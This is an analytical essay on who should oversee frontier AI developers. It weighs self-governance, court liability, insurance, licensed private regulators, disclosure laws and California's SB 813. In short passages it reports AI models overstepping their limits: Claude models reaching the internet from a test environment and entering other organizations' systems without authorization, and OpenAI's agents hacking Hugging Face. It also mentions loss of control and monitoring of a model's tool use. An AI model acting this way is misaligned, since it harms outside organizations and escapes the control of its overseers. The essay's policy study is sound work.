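# Public or private oversight of frontier AI: who should govern it and what the rules should cover

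## What is being overseen, and what public and private oversight mean

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Such models write software, answer research questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A handful of companies build them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Overseeing frontier AI means setting rules for how these developers train, test and release their models, and making sure they follow the rules. Public oversight comes from a body that answers to a government or legislature and acts under law. Private oversight comes from the developer itself, from its industry, or from another organization outside government, such as an auditing firm.

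Private companies make most of the decisions today, partly because of how the technology developed. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, compares AI with the internet, which began as a US Defense Department project. Federal agencies defined the internet's protocols, and the private firms that arrived in the 1990s built on that public design. AI companies, by contrast, laid the foundations of their technology with their own money. Kim cites a Stanford University count in which nearly 90 percent of the notable models of 2024 came from industry. Governments therefore have less say over AI and less knowledge of where it is going, although Kim points out that the companies do not fully understand what they are building either. Governments can still set rules for technology that private firms develop, and Kim gives the example of genetically modified crops. Governments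 did not compete with the biotechnology firms, but they set the conditions under which the crops could enter the food supply and decided who had to show that the crops were safe.

### One model, from training to release

Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, is a convenient example because Anthropic publishes a good deal about how it makes decisions.

The model began with a training run, the computation that produces a model. Anthropic decided when to start the run and how much computing power and what data to use, and it needed no federal permit. According to InstantWiki's *The Claude Fable*, a summary of Anthropic's documents, the company tests snapshots of its models throughout training, so it gets a first look at a model's abilities before the model is finished.

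Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which dangers the company has chosen to test for and what it will do if it finds them. Other leading developers publish similar documents, generally called safety frameworks. In its *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. It also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk due to the model's own misbehavior from "very low" to "low" after models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. METR, an outside group that tests AI models, examined how much the model could speed up AI research, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's view that this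 risk was low. METR also reported on Mythos 5.2, according to the commentator Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). However, Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination of risk, according to InstantWiki.

Deployment means putting a model to use, and internal deployment is use inside the company that built it. Before its release, Mythos 5.2 had helped Anthropic's engineers with software migrations that the company called "otherwise-infeasible" (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). By September, Anthropic had also reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organizations' systems without authorization (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Rules that apply only to products on sale to the public would not cover accidents like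 these inside the company.

Finally, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is available to everyone, while Mythos 5.2 is for organizations that Anthropic has vetted. The company had been more cautious in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Because that model was a large jump in capability, Anthropic decided against general release and gave access only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The company's own policy did not require this, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a set of notes on that model. Anthropic therefore made one of the year's weightier safety decisions on its own judgment, without any rule requiring it.

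The federal government takes part in this sequence mostly at companies' invitation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, evaluates models before release under agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. But the government has also intervened without being asked, even though it had no licensing system for AI models. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic announced two models in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the second of them for a small group of cyberdefenders in collaboration with the US government. Three days later, CSIS reports, the government issued an export-control directive that barred non-US citizens from both. All access to the two models stopped that day, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*.

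### The risks and who pays for them

The debate is mostly about three dangers. A model could help attackers break into computer systems, help someone make a biological weapon, or act against the wishes of the people running it in ways they cannot stop (loss of control). All the US state bills that CSIS compared cover cyberattacks and biological weapons, and most cover loss of control.

The usual case for outside oversight of these dangers rests on what economists call an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the one who decides. Suppose, using invented numbers, that releasing a model would earn its developer $5 billion but carries a 1 percent chance of a disaster that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is 1 percent of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, so society loses from the release unless users also gain a great deal. But a developer worth $300 billion can lose at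 most $300 billion, so its expected loss is 1 percent of that, or $3 billion, and its shareholders come out ahead.

That calculation assumes that courts would make the company pay everything it has, which is doubtful. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws apply to harm from chatbots. Competition also discourages caution. A developer that delays a model for safety bears the losses alone, while everyone, including its rivals, shares the benefit. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, made this point about the September accord described below, arguing that developers are in a race that drives unsafe decisions and that the American people bear the consequences.

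Companies bear some of the consequences of the harm they cause. OpenAI faces a class action over an incident in which its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a serious disaster would ruin any developer's reputation and share price. The argument for oversight is only that this incentive to be careful is too weak for the largest harms. It does not establish who the overseer should be, since courts, insurers, private auditors and public agencies could all, in principle, make a developer take account of damage to outsiders.

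### The five tasks of oversight

Overseers are easier to compare when their job is split into tasks. Someone has to set the standard, test models against it, decide whether to release them, watch for incidents and punish breaches. A public or private body can do any of these tasks.

Anthropic sets a standard when it writes its scaling policy. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) also sets one under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, by using a classified test of hacking ability to determine which models count as "covered frontier models." Testing is private when the developer or METR does it and public when CAISI does. An audit, unlike a test of the model, is an outside check on whether a company follows its stated or required procedures. A company could pass one even if its model had dangers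 that nobody had thought to look for. Developers still make most release decisions. Incidents come to light largely because companies disclose them, though New York's law on frontier models sets a 72-hour reporting deadline.

Government is hardest to replace when it comes to punishment. A private auditor can withdraw a certificate, and a self-regulatory organization (an industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for its members under government supervision) can fine or expel a member. Neither has much power over a company that doesn't need the certificate or the membership, while courts and prosecutors can act against companies that never agreed to be overseen.

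Oversight can be voluntary or compulsory whether it is public or private. CAISI's tests are public oversight, but developers may decline them. A newly approved Illinois law makes a form of private oversight compulsory by requiring developers to bring in outside evaluators.

The table sets four simplified arrangements against the five tasks.

| Task | Developer self-governance | Licensed private auditors | Disclosure law | Public approval agency |
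|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Developer, in its safety framework | Auditors write the details; government sets broad goals and licenses the auditors | Legislature lists the topics; developer fills in the content | Agency |
| Testing | Developer, with outside testers of its choice | Licensed auditor | Developer, which publishes a summary | Agency, or laboratories it trusts |
| Deciding on release | Developer | Developer, though a failed audit may cost it legal protection | Developer | Agency |
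| Watching for incidents | Developer | Developer and auditor | Developer, with a duty to report to a public body | Agency, using compulsory reports |
| Punishing breaches | Company's board; courts under general law | Auditor withdraws approval; government can revoke the auditor's license | Public prosecutors, for missing or false disclosures | Agency, through fines or a ban on the model |

Only the approval agency can forbid a release in advance. Under the other arrangements, the developer decides whether to release, and outsiders can only make a bad release more visible or more expensive. Oversight under a disclosure law is still partly private, because the developer writes most of the standard and runs the tests. The law lets outsiders read the results and lets a prosecutor act if they are false.

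Almost all proposals combine elements from more than one column of the table. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) proposes a mix of testing by developers, assessment by qualified third parties and testing by government, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows. It would make the government's tests mandatory before release for the most advanced models. Governments would keep authority over the requirements but build on practices that industry has already developed. In any such plan, what happens after a bad result matters, because requiring developers to submit a model for testing gives government much less power than allowing it to keep the model off the market.

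### From 2023 to 2026

OpenAI, itself a developer, was an early backer of licensing frontier models. In 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, it publicly called for licensing the most powerful models, according to CSIS. That May, President Biden and Vice President Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. In July, seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, including a promise of internal and external security testing before release. Eight more joined in September, according to *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Biden went further in October with an executive order that imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers.

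Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The law firm Linklaters, in *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, interpreted this as a sign of lighter regulation. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opened with a call to remove "red tape and onerous regulation," and in December Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. California and New York still passed laws on frontier models that year, and the European Union already had its AI Act.

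Federal interest returned in April 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. According to CSIS, the White House briefly explored government review of such models before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, described a process in which models would be released only "after they've been proven safe." In May, CAISI signed its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the agreements as a sharp change from an approach that had put speed first.

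The June executive order was milder than Hassett's remark suggested. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. Officials and companies met at the White House in early August to discuss the details, and the result was a voluntary framework, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. The government did not publish the framework, and it was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A month later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and said outsiders could not determine what it covered. Conner's label is a judgment about how the framework works in practice, and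 it is hard to check while the text stays private.

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that leans toward private oversight. Mascellino describes its four layers: controls on the model during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive everyone's reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing." The accord has no enforcement mechanism, although the signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed it in *The Joint Commitment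 on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path toward a self-regulation standard. Several members of Congress have since proposed a federal regulator instead.

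## Leaving decisions to developers, with courts as the backstop

The September accord left the companies to enforce their own promises. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Supporters of this approach would let developers decide when a model is ready and would rely on courts to make developers pay for any harm it does.

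The leading developers mostly don't defend this as a permanent arrangement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that a careful company can start a "Race to the Top" by "showing by example that responsible practices are possible." He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, which he says makes those companies much more interested in the practice. But the same essay proposes legislation on frontier AI. OpenAI's position is similarly mixed. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that "structured safety documentation should be required" before large training runs continue, but OpenAI was drafting the framework for that documentation itself.

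Some of the most detailed arguments against a government regulator come from Dean Ball, then a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, and at Fathom, a nonprofit. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) wants government to license private overseers, so he would not leave developers entirely alone. But defenders of self-governance rely on the same doubts about public agencies.

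### Why developers might decide better

Developers see what their models can do before anyone else does, and they can act on it the same day. OpenAI acted on such evidence in August 2026, after its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face and early tests suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first cut off research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet, then reviewed them one by one to decide which could safely resume. It also paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. On August 7 it concluded that Astra might have reached the highest danger level in its safety framework, and it began requiring monitoring whenever the model used tools. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing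 power as the activity it monitors.

Governments can also act quickly, but the June export-control directive ended all access to Anthropic's new models. OpenAI, by contrast, could stop only the risky work because its staff knew what each run was for.

A legislature that acts early may also write the wrong rule. Ball gives the example of reasoning models, which developers improve through a great deal of further training after the initial run. Several rules written before this technique identified dangerous models by their characteristics, and Ball points out that they would have missed models that were plainly at the frontier. A company can correct such a mistake in an afternoon, whereas a legislature may need years. Ball sees problems with agencies too. The Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips has outdated computer systems and too little money, although both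 parties support its mission. Companies may also hesitate to share commercial secrets with an agency that could later use the information against them.

The remaining worry is foreign competition. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first," and Ball warns that in a contest with China "every month matters." How much this counts against regulation depends on how long a rule would delay American developers and how far ahead they are. It counts equally against voluntary caution that causes the same delay. Amodei still thinks that developers should slow down, and Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

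I find the argument that developers can act quickly stronger than the argument that they know the most about the risks. Their knowledge is a good reason to have them run the tests and explain the results, but a weaker reason to let them decide how much risk other people should bear, because most of the damage from a disaster would fall on outsiders. The argument from speed also has a weakness, since a company that can tighten its rules in an afternoon can loosen them just as quickly.

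### How a safety framework works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows how a developer turns its discretion into a procedure. It took effect in July and was still the current version on the company's website in early December.

The procedure starts with a capability threshold, an ability that would call for stronger protection if a model had it. One threshold is the ability to give significant help with known chemical or biological weapons to people with, say, an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic attributed roughly this ability to Mythos 5.1.

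Next, Anthropic's staff judge whether a model has crossed the threshold. Its experts weigh test results and other evidence rather than applying a fixed passing score, because Anthropic believes it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will settle the matter. They explain their reasoning in a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis.

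The threshold for automated AI research is the closest to being numerical. Anthropic will treat it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI's contribution plausibly doubles the pace of progress. If developers normally use 3 times as much computing power each year and make their methods 3 times as efficient, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the pace would mean making two years of progress in one, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve that.

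Safeguards take effect when a model crosses a threshold. For the basic weapons threshold, they include classifiers (programs that screen a model's conversations for dangerous content), exemptions for vetted users, rewards for people who find ways around the defenses, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic also thinks every developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects to meet that standard for this threshold but does not guarantee it.

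The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to hold the company to its public mission. The board and the trust need to approve a Risk Report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks. A report must have outside review if the trust asks for it, or if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

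OpenAI assigns the roles similarly. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra was the first model the company placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At that level, the framework requires safeguards during development, even if the company does not plan to release the model.

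Anthropic can also change the policy itself. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic published five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists new definitions for two of the thresholds.

The largest change came in February. In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own. It reasons that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. That concern is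 reasonable, but it also limits what any company's framework can achieve. Anthropic concludes that the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are good enough.

### Negligence and strict liability

Courts can act even when a company has followed its own policy. The relevant law is mostly tort law, which lets people who suffer an injury or loss sue whoever wrongfully caused it. In the United States, tort law is mainly state law, so the rules vary by state.

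Under negligence law, a developer pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $5 billion accident from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. It prevents an expected $25 million of damage a year, so a court that knew these figures would probably find a developer negligent for leaving it out. A developer that installs the safeguard owes nothing if the accident happens anyway, and the victims bear the remaining expected loss of $25 million a year.

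Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its model causes, even if it was careful. This gives it a reason to look for precautions that no court would have known to demand, or to release fewer risky models. American courts apply versions of strict liability to defective products and to some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting. But a company can face large bills for accidents it could not reasonably have prevented.

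Ball thinks the history of American tort law is a warning. Courts began widening companies' liability for their products in the 1960s, and by the 1980s vaccine makers, day-care providers and even town governments were struggling to afford insurance. Later reforms made the system more predictable, but it is still an expensive way to compensate people. Ball reports that roughly half the money awarded reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent under the federal program for vaccine injuries.

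### When a user does the harm

Ball accepts that developers should answer for their own accidents. He thinks OpenAI could, and probably should, face a lawsuit if a model escaped from its test environment and began defrauding people. But he objects to suits over what customers do with a model, which were central to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

Ball compares AI with electricity and the telephone. Fraud victims cannot sue the phone company just because the fraudster used a phone, and Ball argues that a developer could not pay for every misuse of intelligence, just as a power company could not pay for every misuse of electricity. Negligence law usually limits liability to harms that a company could reasonably have foreseen. Ball thinks this limit does little to protect developers, because people use intelligence in everything they do, so almost any misuse of it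 is foreseeable in some sense.

The comparison has a weakness that Ball partly acknowledges. Many of the industries he mentions are among the most heavily regulated in the country, so their protection from lawsuits came alongside public rules. Developers also have far more control over how their product is used than a phone company has over a conversation, since they train models to refuse some requests and screen for others. On foreseeability, a court could ask whether the developer foresaw the misuse that happened, rather than every possible misuse. A company whose own Risk Report describes how a model could help someone make a weapon would find it hard to argue that it did not foresee that harm.

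Ball's practical objections are harder to answer. Juries have awarded very different sums for similar injuries, and most cases end in a settlement or dismissal, which leaves other developers with little guidance. The first real standards for frontier AI might therefore come from judges and jurors with no expertise in it, based on whichever case arrived first. Lawyers also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, a Chinese startup's AI agent that ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business used Manus in a way that injured someone, Anthropic would be by far the easiest target, however small its share of the blame.

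Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, present another problem because their developers usually cannot monitor use and users can remove the safeguards. A plaintiff could always point out that a closed model would have been safer, so Ball expects negligence to become strict liability in practice for anyone who releases weights. Whether that is a flaw depends on how dangerous the model is. It would discourage useful research on modest models, but a model that could help make a biological weapon is riskier to release openly because its developer cannot withdraw it.

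Two legal scholars whom Ball cites see more promise in liability than he does, and their work bears directly on his objections. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from AI* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes treating the training and deployment of some advanced systems as abnormally dangerous activities, subject to strict liability. Jurors would then not have to decide what counts as careful AI development, though they would still set the damages.

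Weil worries more that liability will be too weak. After a sufficiently large catastrophe, the developer could not pay, and there might be no functioning court to order payment. He therefore proposes punitive damages in smaller cases, scaled to the disaster that the same conduct risked. Suppose a release carries a 1 in 10 chance of a $100 million accident and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $1 billion. Because the smaller accident has only a 1 in 10 chance of happening, the court would have to add $10 billion to the award for that accident to make the developer's expected punitive damages equal that loss.

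The arithmetic works, but courts would find it hard to apply. The extra award in this example is 100 times the actual damage, and the Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above a single-digit multiple of the actual damage will be constitutional. Weil's approach answers Ball's worry about jurors setting standards of care, but it gives them the even harder task of estimating the 1 in 10,000 figure, and their guess could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

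Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research organization, wrote *US Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a guide to existing law rather than a plan for changing it. They concluded that developers who neglect safety already risk substantial liability, including for misuse by others, though courts in different states may disagree. Developers who follow industry best practices face less risk. This gives voluntary safety frameworks some legal force, because once several companies screen for weapons requests, a competitor that doesn't will have trouble arguing that its conduct was reasonable. Ball agrees that some liability almost certainly applies today. He and Ramakrishnan differ mainly on whether the uncertainty is tolerable while courts work out the details.

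### Regulation by insurance

Insurers could make liability more effective, since they have money at stake before an accident happens. They can also weaken it, because an insured company has less to lose from carelessness, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when the first effect outweighs the second. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but he discusses insurers' failures at length.

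Insurers reduce risk when they change what their customers do. They can inspect a company, refuse to cover it until it adopts certain practices, make it pay the first part of any loss, and deny claims after gross negligence. Some have paid for safety research or lobbied for stricter regulation. In other cases they have charged too little to win customers, or encouraged customers to treat compliance as a formality and hide information that might be useful in a lawsuit.

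Insurance encourages developers to be safer when premiums reflect each developer's own risk. Suppose several developers each have a 1 percent annual chance of an accident costing $20 billion, and an insurer charges each of them $200 million a year for coverage. If everyone pays the same premium, a developer that halves its risk saves nothing on insurance. If the insurer can verify the improvement and cut that developer's premium to $100 million, the developer has a reason to spend up to $100 million a year on safeguards that achieve it. Insurers must therefore be able to tell safer developers from riskier ones, which is difficult with a new technology that has caused few large losses so far.

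Trout thinks insurers can help less when a product harms its own customers, since a company with a dangerous product already loses business. He expects them to help most with catastrophes that injure outsiders. Customers put little pressure on developers to prevent such harm, a developer may lack the money to pay for it, and founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. But ordinary policies typically exclude these losses. An insurer can cover thousands of house fires because they rarely happen together, but a single AI disaster could cost more than the insurer owns.

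Trout proposes a law that would require a few major developers to insure against catastrophic risks. It would be designed to encourage a single specialized insurer, which he does not expect to appear without government intervention. Ideally the insurer would be a mutual, owned by its customers, so that each developer would help pay for the others' accidents and have a reason to watch them. The law would forbid a developer from using an insurer that it alone owns. Trout also thinks insurance works best when the law makes one party liable regardless of fault, which is close to the opposite of the protection Ball wants for developers.

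Even a well-designed mandate would leave the largest losses uncovered. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, whose release has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, has $20 billion of insurance. The expected loss is $10 billion for society but only $200 million for the insurer, which has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Raising the coverage would narrow the gap, but no private insurer could hold $1 trillion in reserve for one customer. If developers expect the government to pay for the rest, they have even less reason to prevent a disaster.

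## Private overseers licensed or supervised by government

Several proposals would create private organizations solely to set safety standards for frontier developers and check compliance, with government deciding which organizations are qualified. Insurers, by contrast, inspect developers to protect their own money, and courts usually act after the damage is done. Some of the proposals would have several organizations compete for developers' business. Others would have every frontier developer belong to a single body, funded by the industry and supervised by a federal agency, like the one that already oversees American stockbrokers.

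### Regulatory markets

The competitive version comes from *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They argue that legislatures lack the specialized knowledge to turn what the public wants from AI into workable rules. Companies have that knowledge, but letting them write the rules gives the public no say. Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them, and each developer would have to buy oversight from one of them. Companies "must choose a regulator but they have the capacity to choose, and switch," they write in a passage Ball quotes.

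Letting developers switch regulators is meant to reward better oversight methods. Suppose government wants proof that models refuse almost all requests for help with biological weapons. One regulator might pay 40 biologists to write test questions, while another builds an AI system that generates and grades thousands of attempts for a tenth of the price. Developers would move to the cheaper regulator, and the public would lose nothing as long as the automated tests were as good. But someone has to check that they are, because a regulator can also cut its price by testing less.

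Government could sometimes judge private regulators by results, such as by counting frauds or data leaks among each regulator's clients and dropping the regulators with the worst records. Catastrophes are too rare for this. If a lax regulator leaves a developer with a 1 percent annual chance of causing a disaster, the developer still has about a 90 percent chance of getting through ten years without one (0.99 to the tenth power). A strict regulator that cuts the annual risk to 0.1 percent raises that figure to 99 percent. After ten years without a disaster, government would have little idea which regulator was the strict one. It would have to judge their methods instead, which requires some of the technical knowledge that the scheme was supposed to bring in from outside.

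Hadfield and Andrew Freedman have since argued, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, that only government can set minimum standards that bind everyone, decide who is liable for harm, and grant or withdraw the overseers' licenses. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed overseers and where Ball was a fellow. They also cite successful private coordination, such as the railroads' agreement on time zones and track gauges. But the railroads had little reason to cheat, because each wanted its clocks to match its neighbors', whereas a frontier developer that skips a month of testing gains a month on its rivals.

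### Ball's opt-in scheme

Ball names *Regulatory Markets* as one of his main inspirations, but he would make joining voluntary. A legislature would create a commission to license private bodies that had shown technical competence and independence from the industry. In the federal version, its members would include both officials, such as the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and people from outside government appointed by Congress and the president. The commission could investigate and audit the private bodies and revoke their licenses, but it would have no broad power to write rules. Ball keeps its job narrow because he worries that politicians would otherwise add demands unrelated to safety.

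Each licensed body would publish its own technical standards for safety and security. A developer that wanted a certificate would choose a body, which would audit it once a year. Certification would give the developer a safe harbor, meaning legal protection from tort claims over harm that users cause by misusing its model. If a criminal used a certified model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue the criminal but not the developer. If the model broke in by itself while the developer was testing it, the hospital could still sue the developer. The safe harbor would not block claims under civil rights and consumer protection laws, and a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent would lose it.

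Developers would join only if the legal protection were worth more to them than certification costs. Suppose certification costs a developer $20 million a year in audits and delays. If it expects misuse lawsuits to cost $50 million a year, it should join. A more careful competitor that expects to lose only $5 million has little reason to, even though it would pass the audit more easily. The safe harbor by itself therefore appeals most to the developers that expect to lose the most in lawsuits. Ball expects reputation to help, because developers want to sell to large companies in regulated industries, and a government-backed certificate would reassure those customers. He thinks this could matter more to developers than an ordinary fine.

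Ball also sees the voluntary design as a test of which system developers find less burdensome, since they can refuse private oversight and risk lawsuits instead. But this tests only what developers prefer. If a developer chooses private oversight, people injured by misuse of its model would lose the right to sue without having had any part in the choice.

A weaker version would address some of that problem. Ball suggests that the full safe harbor could apply only up to some level of harm, such as $500 million of property damage. Above that level, the developer could have either no protection or a rebuttable presumption, meaning that a court would assume it had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Ball treats the cap as optional, but without one, a certified developer would owe nothing for even the largest disaster that a user caused, unless the victims could show gross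 negligence or worse.

Ball wants more than one private body for several reasons. Competition would hold down costs, and different bodies could try different methods, including AI systems that monitor other AI systems. Some could specialize, because open-weight models need different safeguards from models that run only on the developer's computers, and a startup selling agents built on another company's model has different problems from either. The bodies could operate across state lines, so a developer would not need a separate audit in each state that adopted the scheme. They could also pass safety research between developers, who risk breaking antitrust law if they share it directly.

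### Revoking a lenient regulator's license

Competition among private regulators could lead developers to choose the most lenient one. Ball imagines two frontier developers, Company A and Company B, both considering Private Regulator C because of its reputation for leniency. If C oversees B poorly and one of B's models causes major harm, the commission can revoke C's license, which would end the safe harbor for both companies. A therefore has a reason to avoid C even if A's own models are safe.

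That reason is stronger when revocation is more likely. Suppose A saves $20 million a year by choosing C over a stricter regulator, and losing the safe harbor would cost it $500 million in lawsuits and insurance. A should avoid C if it puts the annual chance of revocation above 4 percent, since 4 percent of $500 million is $20 million. Suppose also that B has a 2 percent chance each year of causing major harm, and that the commission would revoke C's license in half of those cases. The annual chance of revocation is then 1 percent and A's expected loss is only $5 million, so A chooses C. To change A's choice, the commission would have to act on what it finds in its own audits of C, before any disaster.

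Ball's paper also leaves open whether revoking a regulator's license would remove a company's protection for past misuse. If the company loses protection only for future misuse, it can sign up with another regulator and may be exposed for just a few weeks. If it also loses protection for misuse that happened while it was certified, the penalty is severe, but it may fall on a company that passed every audit honestly.

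A commission would hesitate either way. With only a handful of frontier developers, C might certify most of them. Revoking C's license could remove legal protection from much of the American industry at once, during a competition with China in which Ball himself thinks every month matters. Accounting offers a discouraging precedent. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest audit firms, collapsed in 2002 after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in the Enron investigation. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then the firm had lost its clients. In 2005 KPMG, one of the four remaining large firms, admitted to helping clients evade taxes through fraudulent shelters. Prosecutors agreed not to take it to trial in return for $456 million and outside monitoring, and many commentators attributed this to fear of losing another big auditor.

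Ball calls revocation "a blunt instrument" and says he intended it only for serious misconduct. That limit protects regulators from a capricious commission, but it also makes the threat of revocation easier for Company A to ignore. The commission's threats would be more credible if it also had smaller penalties. It could fine regulator C, stop it from taking new clients, or give its existing clients three months to find another regulator.

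### California's law on independent verification organizations

California has adopted a form of licensing without the safe harbor. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a state process for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), private assessors of AI systems. Developers don't have to hire one. In his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the law as the first of its kind in the country. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to write the rules for designating, suspending and removing IVOs.

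Under the law, an IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the payment cannot depend on the result, and the company cannot control the IVO's conclusions. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and funding, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. If the agency uses all the time it has, the first reports will arrive in 2029 at the earliest, which is slow for this industry.

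In a lawsuit over harm from AI, a developer's audit under one of the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The hospital from the earlier example could therefore sue a developer that had passed an audit, and the jury could decide how much weight to give the audit. Under Ball's scheme, a judge would dismiss the claim. A bill in Ohio falls between the two. Hadfield and Freedman report that it would give a developer that submits to an IVO a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. But a plaintiff in a negligence case already has to prove that the defendant was careless, so the presumption would help developers only to the extent that courts demanded stronger proof than usual.

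A 2025 version of SB 813 would have had the state attorney general designate the private overseers, and developers certified by one would have had a defense against claims for personal injury and property damage. A later version, which still appears in GovBuddy's summary of the bill, would have created a California AI Standards and Safety Commission and charged fees to offset its costs. The final law has neither the commission nor the defense. The text gives no reason for the change, but the defense was the hardest part to justify because it would have limited injured people's rights based on a private certificate before anyone knew how reliable such certificates were. Under the final law, courts can examine the audits before deciding how far to trust them.

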